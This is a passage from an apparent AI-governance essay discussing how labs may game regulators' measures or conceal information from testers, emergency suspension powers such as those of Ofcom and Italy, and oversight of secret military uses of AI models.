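Labs may also game whatever officials measure. X apparently left Grok out of its risk reports, which was easier than cheating on a test. The pyramid is harder to game because its second level depends on an attack that others can repeat rather than a score the lab submits. But a lab could still give testers poor access or delay its answers, so concealment needs its own penalty. Officials can also interpret a trigger too broadly, and the appeals are partly meant to address that.

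### Emergencies and secrets

Ofcom's experience supports the objection that emergencies need discretion. In *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety says that the court process for blocking a site does not allow particularly speedy action. He suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order a company to act temporarily in urgent cases, with limits and safeguards. A regulator with a detailed statute can therefore still lack a fast tool. Italy's suspension of ChatGPT shows that a legislature can provide one beforehand, and the 72-hour rule would provide one too. No rule can provide a trigger for a danger that nobody has imagined. Officials would then have to use some other law, as Lutnick did, but they could still give reasons and set an end date.

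Military uses are the hardest case. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that national security AI is separating permanently from commercial AI, and that the public will not be able to see or govern it. Grogan's broader argument assumes that larger training runs have largely stopped producing progress, and AI's advances since then make that assumption look outdated. A narrower but stronger point is that a government with its own copy of a model's weights no longer depends on the supplier's policies, so the supplier would find it almost impossible to enforce a usage limit in a contract. Only a law or the military's own rules could then restrict how the government uses the model.

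A rule can be public even if the operations it governs are secret. Anyone can read the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and Congress could publish a definition of mass surveillance without revealing whom an agency is watching. Checking whether the government obeys is harder. Inspectors with security clearances could do it, or a court could. Congress created a court in 1978 to review secret surveillance requests, but for decades its judges heard almost only the government's side. The public learned from a leak in 2013 that they had approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records.
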